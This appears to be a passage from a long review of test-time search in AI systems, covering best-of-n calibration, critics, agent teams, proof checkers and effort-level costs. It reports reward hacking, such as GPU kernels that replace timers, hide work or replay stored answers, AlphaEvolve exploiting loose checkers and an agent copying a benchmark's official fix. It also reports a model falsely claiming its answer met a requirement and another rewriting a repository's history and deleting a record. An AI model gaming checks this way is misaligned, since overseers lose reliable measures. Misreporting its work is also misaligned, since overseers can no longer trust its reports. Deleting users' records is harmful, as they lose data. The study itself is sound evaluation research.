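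Familiarity is also a poor guide when the common answer is wrong. The rounding bug in the bill-splitting example appeared in 18% of the candidates, so caution would have penalized it only lightly, if at all. A correct proof could also lose points for being unusual.

Each candidate needs two forward passes (runs of a network over the text) beyond the one that produces its score. Yu and colleagues put the added computation at about the same order as the scoring itself. The passes can run in parallel, so they need not add much delay, but the total computation grows in proportion to *n*. Because the predictor learns the internal representations of one reward model, replacing that model means training a new predictor.

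### Training for the search

A developer who knows in advance how a model will search can train it for that purpose. Ordinary training teaches a model to give a good single answer, but for best-of-*n* it may be better to produce an excellent answer occasionally, since the search discards the rest. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) convert the reward for each answer into its rank among the base model's answers to the same prompt, reshape the ranks to suit the planned search, and train on the result. They report win rates after the search 3–8% better than with existing training methods. They also applied the idea to the case where an attacker tries a harmful request many times and keeps the worst response.

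This approach makes the search more productive but gives no rule for when to stop. It also ties training to a particular search procedure, which is awkward when callers choose their own budgets.

### One limit for many prompts

HedgeTune finds a threshold for the average over prompts, which can hide serious harm on some of them. Suppose a scorer ranks answers correctly on 90% of prompts and has the flawed top 5% on the other 10%. Going from four candidates to 64 raises the average true reward across all prompts from 0.78 to 0.89, so calibrating on all of them together favors the larger search. But on the 10% of prompts where the scorer is flawed, the same change lowers the average true reward from 0.62 to 0.04.

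*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated robots. The system samples possible movements, predicts the outcome of each with a deliberately inaccurate simulator, and carries out the one that looks best. Across 60 tasks, going from one candidate to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%. On one task, handing over a soda, the rate fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75. That comparison used ten attempts per setting, and the researchers picked the task because it showed the effect clearly.

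A softer lottery helped them modestly, but the useful setting depended on the simulator's error. They report gains at λ = 16 when the simulated arm responded too weakly, at 8 when it responded too strongly and at 2 when the object positions were noisy. They also tried the calibrated weights of Wang and colleagues, which raised safe completions from 34 to 43 out of 50 in one group of tasks. Under a different simulator error, the same weights reduced safe completions and increased safety violations. A deployer usually doesn't know which error the scorer has.

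The threshold can move even when the scorer and the candidates stay the same. In *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, and Tulu-3 8B, an open reward model, scored them all. When the reward model was given the question and answer in the usual format, accuracy peaked at 64 candidates and hardly declined after that. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at four candidates and was six percentage points lower at 256. Removing the question was only part of the cause. When the researchers kept the usual chat layout but replaced the question with a fixed placeholder, accuracy peaked at 96 and any decline after that was too small to establish. A routine change to a prompt template could therefore invalidate an earlier calibration.

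Their larger survey is more reassuring. They tested 13 reward models on five types of task, which makes 65 pairs, with 32 answers per prompt. In only six pairs were the top-scoring eighth of answers worse than average, and all six involved writing Python programs. In one pair, answer quality rose and then fell as the search grew. In three others, any search at all made the answers worse, including with a reward model of 340 billion parameters. The danger also depended on which language model had written the answers, so the reward model alone doesn't determine how much search is safe.

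The same paper tests a simple rule for capping *n*. The researchers checked on half the prompts whether the top-scoring answers were worse than average, and if so, they capped *n* at the best value found. On the other half, the cap improved accuracy by about nine percentage points in the six bad pairs and by less than one point across all 65. A tuned lottery did about as well. This supports using calibration to fix the bad pairs, at least for pools of 32 answers. Gui and colleagues prove that no such pool can rule out a decline at larger *n*, because a flaw rare enough to be almost undetectable in 32 answers can dominate in a larger pool.

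It would be better to set the limit separately for each prompt, without labels. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) attempt this in *Best-of-Tails*, a method that moves towards a strict lottery or a more cautious one depending on how the candidates' proxy scores bunch near the top of the scale. It beat fixed rules on several benchmarks. But one can't tell from the scores alone whether the high scorers are good answers or bad ones. In Gui and colleagues' survey, a cruder measure of the spread of top scores was worse than chance at predicting where a cap would help, though they did not have the data to test Best-of-Tails itself.

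If we had trusted labels for all of a prompt's candidates, we could return the best one and would not need a threshold. Calibration is therefore useful only where trusted judgments are too slow or expensive to get for every request but practical to get for a sample.

### The cost of calibration

Suppose a deployer handles 40 types of task and calibrates each on 200 prompts, as many examples as Wang and colleagues used. Suppose also that a person takes three minutes to judge an answer and earns $40 an hour, so each label costs $2.

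| What people label | Labels | Hours of work | Cost per calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 answers to each prompt | 256,000 | 12,800 | $512,000 |
| All 256 answers to each prompt | 2,048,000 | 102,400 | $4.1 million |
| Only the winners at *n* = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 | up to 72,000 | up to 3,600 | up to $144,000 |

Labelling only the winners requires far fewer labels, because the deployer needs to know how good the returned answers are and the search never returns most of the pool. However, the estimates are less precise. With 200 prompts, the measured accuracy at each *n* has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points, so a decline of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

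A new model, a new scorer or a change in what users ask can make the old calibration out of date. With four recalibrations a year, the cheapest option costs up to $576,000. An automatic judge at one cent per label would reduce that to $2,880. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language model or a larger reward model as the judge. This is reasonable, but the threshold is then only as good as that judge.

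Screening can further reduce the labelling needed. Gui and colleagues found that standard ranking accuracy, which is how often a reward model places a correct answer above an incorrect one, was almost as good as their specialised measure at predicting where a cap would help. A deployer could start with this check and then concentrate its labelling on the task types that look doubtful. The check still needs some trusted labels, and it won't catch a rare flaw at the top of the ranking.

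It is unclear whether any deployer does this. Sriraman and Block describe best-of-*n* as widely used in practice, but none of these papers reports a product that uses soft best-of-*n*, Best-of-Poisson, HedgeTune, caution or the other methods. Several of the researchers work at companies that could adopt them, including Google, JPMorganChase and Mitsubishi Electric, but their published tests use benchmarks and simulations. A company might use such a method without announcing it, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that none does. So far, the evidence for these methods comes from experiments with mostly small models, and there is no public record of how well a calibrated limit works on real traffic.

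## What search-heavy systems have shown

There is much more public evidence about systems that search hard against an automatic scorer, because their developers have often described what went wrong. The problems depended largely on how easily the search could exploit the scorer. Proof checkers are very hard to exploit, but it proved very easy to exploit a timer that runs alongside the program it measures.

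### Speed tests

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, the type of chip that does most AI computation. Faster kernels save money, so several groups have built systems that write many versions of a kernel and keep the fastest. A test program checks each version's output against a trusted reference, then times the version. Because the version usually runs on the same machine as the test program, it can interfere with the result.

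In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. The company reported speedups of 10 to 100 times. Within days, outside programmers ran the published kernels and found that some were slower than ordinary code. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. *CUDA Agent* (2026), a later project with the same aim, mentions this exploit when it introduces its own precautions.

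Models also learn such tricks when developers use speed as a reward in training. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a model that created extra streams, which are separate queues of work for the processor. This distorted the timing and produced a reported 18-fold speedup, although the computation was no faster. The paper warns that exploits like this often take careful human inspection to find. *Kevin* (2025) describes models that copied the reference program, or wrapped a broken kernel in code that fell back on the reference whenever the kernel failed. The developers responded by giving zero reward to any kernel that contained certain words, such as "try" and "except". Such a ban is easy to apply, but it only stops tricks that somebody has already seen.

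*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) counts how often agents do this. Its developers combined checks on the running kernel with a language model that reads the code, and together these rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total.

| Exploit | How it works | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | Computes with fewer digits, then converts the result back to the required format | 259 | 6.4% |
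| Altered timer | Replaces the function that measures the running time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hidden work | Moves computation to a stream that the timer does not record | 100 | 2.5% |
| Replayed output | Stores correct answers during the correctness check and returns them during the timing | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | Several rarer tricks | 29 | 0.7% |

The count includes only exploits that the checks caught, so the true share could be higher. The most common exploit, computing with fewer digits, is hard to spot from the timing alone because the kernel does run faster and its speedup looks ordinary.

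*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes a similar project in which the agents could see the whole codebase. Some early runs reported speedups of more than 1,000 times because a kernel could return a stored copy of the answer after its first run and still pass the correctness check. The researchers tightened the evaluation rules, and people did not review or edit the kernel code. This saves a lot of reading, but it makes the reliability of the results depend on the rules. The exploit was noticeable because the false speedup was so large, and a false gain of 10% would attract much less attention.

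### Critics of unfinished work

A long agent task often produces nothing that can be timed or tested until the end. Some systems therefore use a critic, usually another language model, to judge unfinished work and steer the search. An early analysis, *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, found that tree search beat simply ranking the candidates only when the critic was right at least about 90% of the time. Models at the time didn't reliably reach that level on database queries or mathematics, and tree search was 10 to 20 times slower.

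Models have improved a lot since then, but judging partial work is still difficult. In Probe-and-Resume, an experiment from October 2026, tree search produced no significant gain, and the critics it used to rank partial work did little better than chance.

Returning to an earlier point in a task helps only if the model had done something useful by then. *Returning to Development States* (2026) compared two ways to spend a fixed token budget on command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a low-cost model. One method made three fresh attempts. The other made one attempt and then up to two more from saved copies of its working environment. Restarting from saved copies succeeded in only 6 of 25 runs, and fresh attempts did better. On one task, however, restarting from a saved copy rescued 67% of failed attempts, while fresh attempts succeeded 38% of the time.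 Useful midpoints were too rare across the tasks for restarting to be the better method overall.

A tree search can also fail because it spreads its budget badly. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov and Kuratov (2026) found that one popular design became less accurate as its budget grew, both on GSM8K and on a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. After they changed how the search chooses among possible steps, more search helped again with the same model. Most of the improvement came from Sequential Halving, a rule that gives every option an equal share of the budget, drops the worse half and repeats the process with the rest. Accuracy can therefore fall even when the search has not exploited its scorer.

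Even an accurate critic can do harm when the system acts on its warnings. A summary of *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* describes a critic that gave a failing run a higher risk score than a successful one 94% of the time. Interrupting the agent in response to these scores lowered its success rate by up to 26 percentage points in some cases and had no effect in others.

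A critic that is usually right can still lower an agent's success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks, and a critic flags 80% of the runs that would fail and 10% of those that would succeed. If interrupting the agent rescues a tenth of the flagged failures and derails half of the flagged successes, the rescues add 2.4 percentage points to the success rate and the derailments subtract 3.5, for a net loss of 1.1 points.

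A critic's effect on a search also depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) studies critics in automated searches for machine-learning models that work on tables of data. A search that keeps its best result so far can tolerate mistakes with no consistent bias, because they only waste some attempts. A consistent bias against the better options is more harmful, since the search may never try them. The paper found no level of capability above which a critic is always safe. It recommends running the same search without the critic, at the budget the deployer intends to use, and comparing the results. This is sensible, although it roughly doubles the computation needed for the test.

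Critics seem to do better with smaller decisions. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), an agent proposes several actions at each turn and the critic, an off-the-shelf language model, picks one. Pass rates rose significantly, and the agent needed almost half as many turns because the critic rejected unproductive actions. It is probably easier to see that a command has already failed twice than to predict whether a half-finished project will succeed. The researchers call the results preliminary and the method "computationally very expensive".

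A critic can also test the work instead of guessing. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) describes a critic that is itself an agent, working in a copy of the environment as it stands at that step. It is instructed to stop pursuing the original task and check the work against the live state of the application. It then writes a critique and, if it finds a mistake, supplies code for a better next step. Such a critic can look up whether a record exists rather than rely on the first agent's account. But each check requires a separate agent run and a copy of the environment, which is easy to make for a software sandbox and much harder for a bank account or a conversation with a customer.

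### A robot planner and its simulator

Khattar and colleagues' robots, described earlier, chose their movements with a simulator that the researchers had deliberately made inaccurate. In *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined Cosmos Policy, a system with naturally occurring flaws. Cosmos Policy is a world action model, which means it generates possible movements, predicts the camera images that would follow, and estimates the value of each option. They tested it in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, where they played out eight candidate movements twice each in 263 situations.

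Choosing the movement with the highest estimated value succeeded 1.66 percentage points less often than choosing at random. The 95% confidence interval, calculated by resampling whole episodes, ran from 0.71 to 2.49 points worse. Much of the loss came from a task that involved turning on a stove, but highest-value choices still did worse on average without it.

A better scorer would probably have helped only a little. The researchers calculated that an oracle that knew how the movements had turned out would have gained 1.40 points over random choice, with an interval that included zero. In 82% of the situations, every candidate led to the same outcome both times, so the scorer's choice made no difference.

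The audit also found a fault in the simulator. After a restart, an old copy of the simulation could remain in memory. If the software deleted that copy at the wrong moment, it damaged the live simulation's image buffer, and the robot received frozen or noisy pictures without any error message. The researchers caught this by filling each buffer with a marker before the simulator drew a picture, then checking whether the marker was still there.

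The simulator fault affected 8 of 1,200 episodes when the robot acted without a search, and none of 40 when it drew eight candidates in a simple way. When the robot planned ahead, with separate predictions of future images and values, the fault affected up to 65% of episodes. That figure comes from a non-standard setup, and no official benchmark result depends on it. But any comparison of planning with direct action in that setup would mostly have measured the effect of the fault.

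### Teams that share progress

Agents in a team can share discoveries while the search is still running. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. Several copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 recorded results, failures and evidence in a shared file system. They had no leader or assigned roles. They were instructed to start with different approaches and to adopt another agent's only after seeing a clearly better result.

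Teams of three communicating agents solved 4.6% of games on average, while the best of three independent agents solved 1.4%. For groups of five, the figures were 8.0% and 2.2%. Park and colleagues calculate that 13 independent agents would match a team of three and 33 would match a team of five. They summarize this as *k* communicating agents matching 4*k* independent ones.

The multiplier is uncertain because it depends heavily on a few solo runs. The five-agent teams succeeded in only four of the 25 games. Independent agents had 64 solo runs per game, and the published success rates imply that in two of those four games exactly one solo run succeeded. If either of those runs had failed, it would have taken all 64 solo runs to match the team. One more success in either game would have lowered that number from 33 to about 26. The evidence that teams have an advantage is much stronger. On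 a game called LP85, five-agent teams succeeded in 65% of their trials, while all 64 solo runs failed.

Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a task has *m* stages, and agent *i* needs time *X*<sub>*ij*</sub> to complete stage *j*. Independent agents finish when the fastest of them has completed every stage alone. A team that shares each advance needs only the fastest agent at each stage:

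*T*<sub>independent</sub> = min<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *X*<sub>*ij*</sub>, and *T*<sub>team</sub> = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> min<sub>*i*</sub> *X*<sub>*ij*</sub>.

If one agent needs one hour for the first stage and nine for the second, and another needs eight and two, each would take ten hours alone, but together they take three. With only one stage, the two formulas are identical and communication doesn't help.

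The model assumes that agents can tell when a stage is complete. In ARC-AGI-3 they can, because they move to the next level. This is harder in Terminal-Bench, where the official test runs only after the agents have finished. In one task, agents set up a mailing list, and the checks available to them cover subscribing but not unsubscribing or delivering announcements. Teams of two solved 60.7% of Terminal-Bench tasks, while at least one of two independent agents solved 62.4% and a single agent solved 52.5%. Park and colleagues ran only a few trials and treat these results as descriptive evidence.

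Communication also failed when agents had too little budget. Below about 400,000 output tokens per agent, independent agents did better on the games than communicating ones. On LP85, five agents sharing one agent's usual number of moves never got past the first level. With full budgets, the five-agent teams used about 24 million output tokens, nearly twice as many as five independent agents. But independent agents would have needed 4.9 times as many tokens as the teams to match their success rate.

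Teams also did well on tasks with numerical scores. In one, agents had 96 hours to build the smallest program that recognizes handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. A team of four got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents and 2,461 for the best known human design.

This scorer leaks a little information about the test set, because the agents could submit programs and learn their accuracy, though they couldn't see the images. The winning program scored 99.41% on 10,000 test images, passing by one image. A program that would recognize 99.35% of new digits has better than one chance in four of passing such a test. A search that submits many programs whose true accuracy is just below the standard will therefore find some that pass by luck. The human design, at 99.40%, may have benefited in the same way, so the size comparison is still reasonable.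 Accuracy on new digits may be slightly lower than reported.

Several small teams of agents can outperform one large team. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided 100 agents into ten separate teams of ten and kept the best team's result. This beat 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 long tasks, including writing kernels and formal proofs. It also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where they tested one. Independent agents produce many results to choose from, but the average quality is low, and a single large team produces only one result, which leaves nothing to select from.

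In *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery*, Lin, Lim and colleagues (2026) found a similar balance when searching for equations that fit scientific data. Generating every proposal at once did poorly, and so did refining one proposal at a time. The best number of proposals per round generally grew with the total budget. Their main measure is accuracy on the same data the equations were fitted to, so the results show how to raise the proxy reward efficiently, which is not quite the same as finding the right equation.

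### Mathematical constructions

Many open problems in mathematics ask for an object with an extreme property, such as the densest packing or the smallest set that satisfies some rule. A program can often score these objects directly. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 such problems. The system matched the best known results in most cases and improved on several. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours.

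AlphaEvolve mostly wrote programs that searched for mathematical objects, rather than writing the objects itself. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to a language model could therefore lead to a cheap search through millions of objects. For a relatively easy problem, the language-model calls cost only a few dollars. But the scorer may have to evaluate millions of candidates for every program the model writes, which gives the search many chances to find a flaw in the scorer.

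Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited loopholes instead of solving the problem. Sometimes it exploited checkers that tested only a limited number of points for a condition that should hold everywhere, such as a function being positive. Other exploits relied on unreliable answers from cheap language models that were part of the setup. In some problems the search also drifted towards trivial solutions, and the researchers had to design a checker that steered it away from them.

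Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and a loose checker tests only 1,001 evenly spaced points. A search can find a function that passes at every tested point but dips below zero between two of them. Testing more points still leaves room for narrower dips. A sound checker also limits how steep the function can be. If the slope is never steeper than *L* and the tested points are a distance *h* apart, the function can't fall more than *Lh*/2 below its value at the nearest tested point. With *L* = 50 and *h* = 0.001, a checker that requires a value of at least 0.025 at every tested point guarantees that the function is never negative, but it also rejects some valid functions.

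Researchers using AlphaEvolve report that users who knew the subject always got much better results than those who didn't. In one problem, the system at first found only weak constructions. When the researchers told it what size was possible, but not how to achieve it, it quickly found much better ones and eventually reached that size.

A good score on the cases a computer has tested does not prove that a construction always works. For one family of problems, the researchers asked AlphaEvolve for small sets of points that contain a line in every direction and scored its programs on many large primes. They then used Deep Think to derive formulas and proofs. In one three-dimensional case, AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, turned the proof into Lean code. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes,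 so the mathematicians checked the argument by hand. They also checked the five-dimensional argument by hand.

### Proof checkers

Lean rejects invalid proofs unless it has a bug, so extra search is safe no matter how many wrong proofs it submits. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), GPT-5.4 produced verified solutions to 95.0% of 423 program specifications in Lean when it had up to 50 rounds. Even with a reliable checker, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini solved only 17.7% of a harder subset, and going from 10 rounds to 50 added just three solutions there.

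How much search helps also depends on the difficulty of the proof step. *ShannonProver* (2026) describes agents that write machine-checked proofs in cryptography. One agent that could go back and correct itself was enough for routine steps. For harder steps, such as finding a property that remains true throughout a computation, starting more agents from shared checkpoints helped.

The remaining weakness is that the statement Lean checks can be incomplete or wrong. For the function that splits a restaurant bill, a proof that the shares always add up to the total would rule out the rounding bug. But a function that charges the whole bill to the first person also satisfies that statement. Lean would accept the proof, and only a person who read the statement would notice that it doesn't require a fair split. Mathematical statements can fail in a similar way. If a definition is mistranslated into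 Lean so that no object satisfies it, any claim about all such objects is true simply because there are none.

People therefore have much less to read, but they need to read it carefully. Around the start of August 2026, OpenAI published ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a proof in Lean. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's explanation that people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote the Lean proofs. Someone who trusts Lean doesn't have to check every step of those proofs, but does have to read the formal statements, and any new definitions they use, to check that the model translated each claim correctly.

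The following month OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluid flow. According to company figures reported in noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, about 10,000 agents working at once found the solution in 88 hours and needed another 17 hours to write it in Lean. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalize the 166-page paper, assuming 40 hours for a page of an undergraduate textbook and 20 times that for a page of research.

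Comparing 132,800 hours with 17 exaggerates the reduction in total work, because many agents worked in parallel during those 17 hours. If all 10,000 ran the whole time, they spent 170,000 agent-hours on the formalization, more than Cook's estimate for people. But the enormous saving in human time is what matters for oversight.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted its largest release, only part of which had been through a checker. It contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly 9% led to a published result. The total is useful for judging how often the model falls short. When the August results came out, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) had pointed out that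 OpenAI did not say how many problems it had paid to attempt without finding a solution.

The search took little work compared with the reading it created. OpenAI estimated that each result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). If each failed attempt took the same amount, the total was equivalent to about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each successful problem.

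About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's November 2026 post *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. People have to check or formalize the arguments in the remaining 400 or so. If an expert needed 20 hours to read each one, reading them all would take 8,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. For the 325 or so with proof code, someone still has to compare the formal statement with the claim in the manuscript.

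OpenAI had warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors, and it withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. Lean would have rejected the faulty step. Without a formal proof, an expert checking either of the dependent papers would have had to find the mistake in a different manuscript.

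## What a request costs and how deployers limit it

Few deployers will ever run a search as large as OpenAI's mathematics project, but every request that runs a search costs money. Deployers mostly control this cost by limiting tokens, minutes or dollars. These limits keep costs down, but they are only loosely related to how hard the search optimizes for a high score from its scorer.

### The parts of the bill

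Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, give a simple formula for the cost of a search with *k* candidates:

cost ≈ *k*(*C*<sub>p</sub> + *C*<sub>v</sub>) + *C*<sub>o</sub>.

*C*<sub>p</sub> is the cost of proposing one candidate, *C*<sub>v</sub> is the cost of verifying it, and *C*<sub>o</sub> is the cost of coordinating the search. Suppose writing one version of the bill-splitting function costs 2 cents, running the tests on it costs 0.1 cents, and coordination costs 5 cents in total. Fifty versions then cost $1.10. Replacing the tests with a language model that judges each version for 2 cents would raise the total to $2.05. A monitor that read every candidate would add another term inside the brackets.

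Coordination overhead stays fixed only if the candidates work independently. If every agent in a team reads every other agent's report, the overhead grows roughly with the square of the team's size.

Each extra candidate costs about the same as the one before but usually adds less to the chance that the pool contains a correct answer. If each has an independent 10% chance of being correct, the first adds 10 percentage points, the eleventh adds 3.5 and the thirty-first adds 0.4. At 2.1 cents per candidate, one percentage point costs 0.2 cents with the first candidate, 0.6 cents with the eleventh and 5 cents with the thirty-first.

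Zhao and Ren suggest that a deployer add candidates only while the gain in the returned answer's accuracy per unit of computation stays above some minimum. They recommend measuring this gain separately for easy and hard requests. Measuring it requires trusted labels, so it has much the same practical difficulty as calibrating *n*.

### Paying in money or in time

A parallel search multiplies the bill by the number of attempts but adds little delay, because the attempts run at the same time. The user still has to wait for the slowest attempt, though. If one attempt in twenty takes more than two minutes, a search with 50 attempts has a 92% chance of including at least one that slow. A deployer can avoid most of this wait by scoring whatever has arrived after a minute and abandoning the rest, but it still pays for the tokens the abandoned attempts produced.

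A serial search raises both the bill and the delay. Each step has to wait for the one before, and an agent usually sends the model the whole history of the task every time it asks for the next action. Suppose the task starts with *s* tokens of instructions and code, and each call to the model adds *a* tokens. Over *m* calls, the model receives

*ms* + *am*(*m* − 1)/2

input tokens. With *s* = 5,000 and *a* = 1,000, an agent that makes 15 calls sends 180,000 tokens, while one that makes 30 calls sends 585,000. Twice as many calls therefore cost more than three times as much input. Providers soften this with prompt caching, which lets them charge less for text that the model has already processed, but the tokens still add up.

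### What higher effort buys

Most callers choose an effort level rather than *k* or *m*, and the model decides how long to reason and how many tools to call. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares effort to what economists call a credence good, whose buyers can't tell how much of it they needed even after receiving it. Someone whose agent fixes a bug at high effort doesn't learn whether low effort would have fixed it too.

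To find out, the researchers ran eight models at several effort levels on the same four benchmarks. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, and four open-weight models (GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash). Two of the benchmarks consist of questions that need only a single reply. AIME 2026 has 30 competition mathematics problems, which each model attempted ten times per level, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, with four attempts each. The other two test agents, with one attempt per task and level. They were the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and a sample of 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, in which an agent repairs or extends real software. The project cost about $14,000, even though the researchers stopped at "xhigh" for the OpenAI and Anthropic models because the "max" level was too expensive.

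Higher effort usually raised accuracy. On Terminal-Bench, for example, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 49.4% of tasks at low effort and 70.8% at xhigh.

The waste was on easy tasks. Among tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest level cost 42 times as much as the lowest in the most extreme case. On Terminal-Bench, going from low to xhigh multiplied the cost by only 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5.

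On SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's average cost for these always-solved tasks rose from $0.27 to $1.24. The number of model calls nearly doubled, from 14.7 to 28.4, while the charge for input tokens rose from $0.17 to $0.60. The growing history accounts for 43 of the 97 extra cents. This comparison excludes harder tasks, where high effort may be worth its price, but users often can't tell in advance which kind of task they have.

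Turning reasoning off altogether did not reliably save money either. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every reasoning setting, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. Each call sent the history again, and the tasks cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off.

Sun and colleagues also priced the user's time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. This raised Sol's average cost at xhigh, on the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it always solved, from $1.24 to $4.62, an increase equal to about six minutes of waiting. The higher figure is probably too high for many users of coding agents, who often do something else while they wait, but it also leaves out the time the agent's tools take to run.

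### Tasks lost at higher effort

A model can fail tasks at a higher effort level that it solved at a lower one. On Terminal-Bench, each of the eight models failed at its highest level on at least one task it had solved at its lowest. When Sol went from high to xhigh, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

With one attempt per task, chance alone can produce such losses. If an agent has an 80% chance of solving a task at either level, the probability that it succeeds at the lower level and fails at the higher one is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. Over 89 such tasks, about 14 losses and 14 gains would be normal.

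The researchers therefore looked at DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks whose developers had published four runs per task at each effort level. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. Every model still lost tasks between every pair of neighboring levels, and Claude Sonnet 5 gained seven tasks and lost twelve from high to xhigh. But Sun and colleagues say the rate is comparable to chance, and an agent that solves a task a quarter of the time can easily fail it four times in a row. Someone who pays for a single run at the highest level therefore has no guarantee of keeping what a cheaper run would have solved, though the data don't show that extra effort makes particular tasks harder.

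### More effort, different behavior

Each SWE-Bench Pro task comes from the history of a real software project, and in the original test environment that history could still contain the fix that the project's developers had written. GPT-5.6 Sol read this fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh.

In one task, Sol with reasoning off repaired the fault from its description and the code, in 15 calls and for $0.19. At xhigh, it did the same work, then searched the project's history, found the official fix and copied it over its own. It confirmed that the two files matched byte for byte before submitting. This run took 27 calls and cost $1.00, and both runs passed.

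The researchers then removed the history and blocked most network access. Sol still tried to look up answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh, without success. It had solved 61.4% of tasks at low effort and 77.3% at xhigh in the original environment, but solved 59.1% at both levels in the corrected one. With only 44 tasks, each of these solve rates has a margin of error of about 14 points, so more effort could still help Sol moderately. Kimi K3 did improve with effort in the corrected environment, from 54.5% at its lowest level to 70.5% at its highest.

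Finding an existing fix inflates an agent's score on a benchmark meant to measure problem solving, though a programmer with a real bug might welcome it. More effort gave the agent more chances to find this shortcut, just as more candidates give best-of-*n* more chances to find a flaw in its scorer.

Agents also checked their own work more at higher effort. On the Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort settings, its average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On the tasks it failed at both settings, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5, so more checking didn't always change the result.

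Sometimes the agent checked the wrong thing. In a task about designing a DNA insertion, Sol at its highest level reported that its answer met a numerical requirement, but the answer failed the benchmark's own test, which the low-effort answer passed. In another task, GLM-5.2 at maximum effort removed sensitive data from a code repository so thoroughly that it rewrote the project's history and deleted a record it should have preserved.

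### Starting low and escalating

Sun and colleagues propose laddering to avoid using high reasoning effort on easy tasks. The method runs a task at the lowest reasoning level and checks the result. If the result fails the check, it makes one fresh attempt at the highest level.

Suppose low effort costs *c*<sub>L</sub> and succeeds with probability *p*, and high effort costs *c*<sub>H</sub>. The ladder then costs *c*<sub>L</sub> + (1 − *p*)*c*<sub>H</sub> on average, which is less than *c*<sub>H</sub> when *p* exceeds *c*<sub>L</sub>/*c*<sub>H</sub>. At Sol's prices of $0.27 and $1.24, low effort would need to succeed on only 22% of tasks for the ladder to save money. But those prices come from tasks that Sol always solved, and failed attempts may cost more.

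Compared with always using the highest level, laddering reduced the median cost by 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, it reduced the cost for four models and increased it for the other four, including by 88% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

The paper also reports that laddering solved at least as many tasks as the highest level for every model on every benchmark. The researchers calculated this by combining their recorded runs and assuming a perfect check, rather than by running the ladder live. Under that assumption, the ladder solves every task that either level solved, so this result was guaranteed and the savings are more informative.

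The ladder also gets two attempts where fixed high effort gets one. To allow for this, the researchers used the DeepSWE runs to compare three policies that all permit a second attempt. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| First attempt, then retry after a failure | Tasks solved | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Low, then low | 59.6% | $1.69 |
| Low, then xhigh | 76.8% | $3.80 |
| Xhigh, then xhigh | 79.9% | $6.04 |

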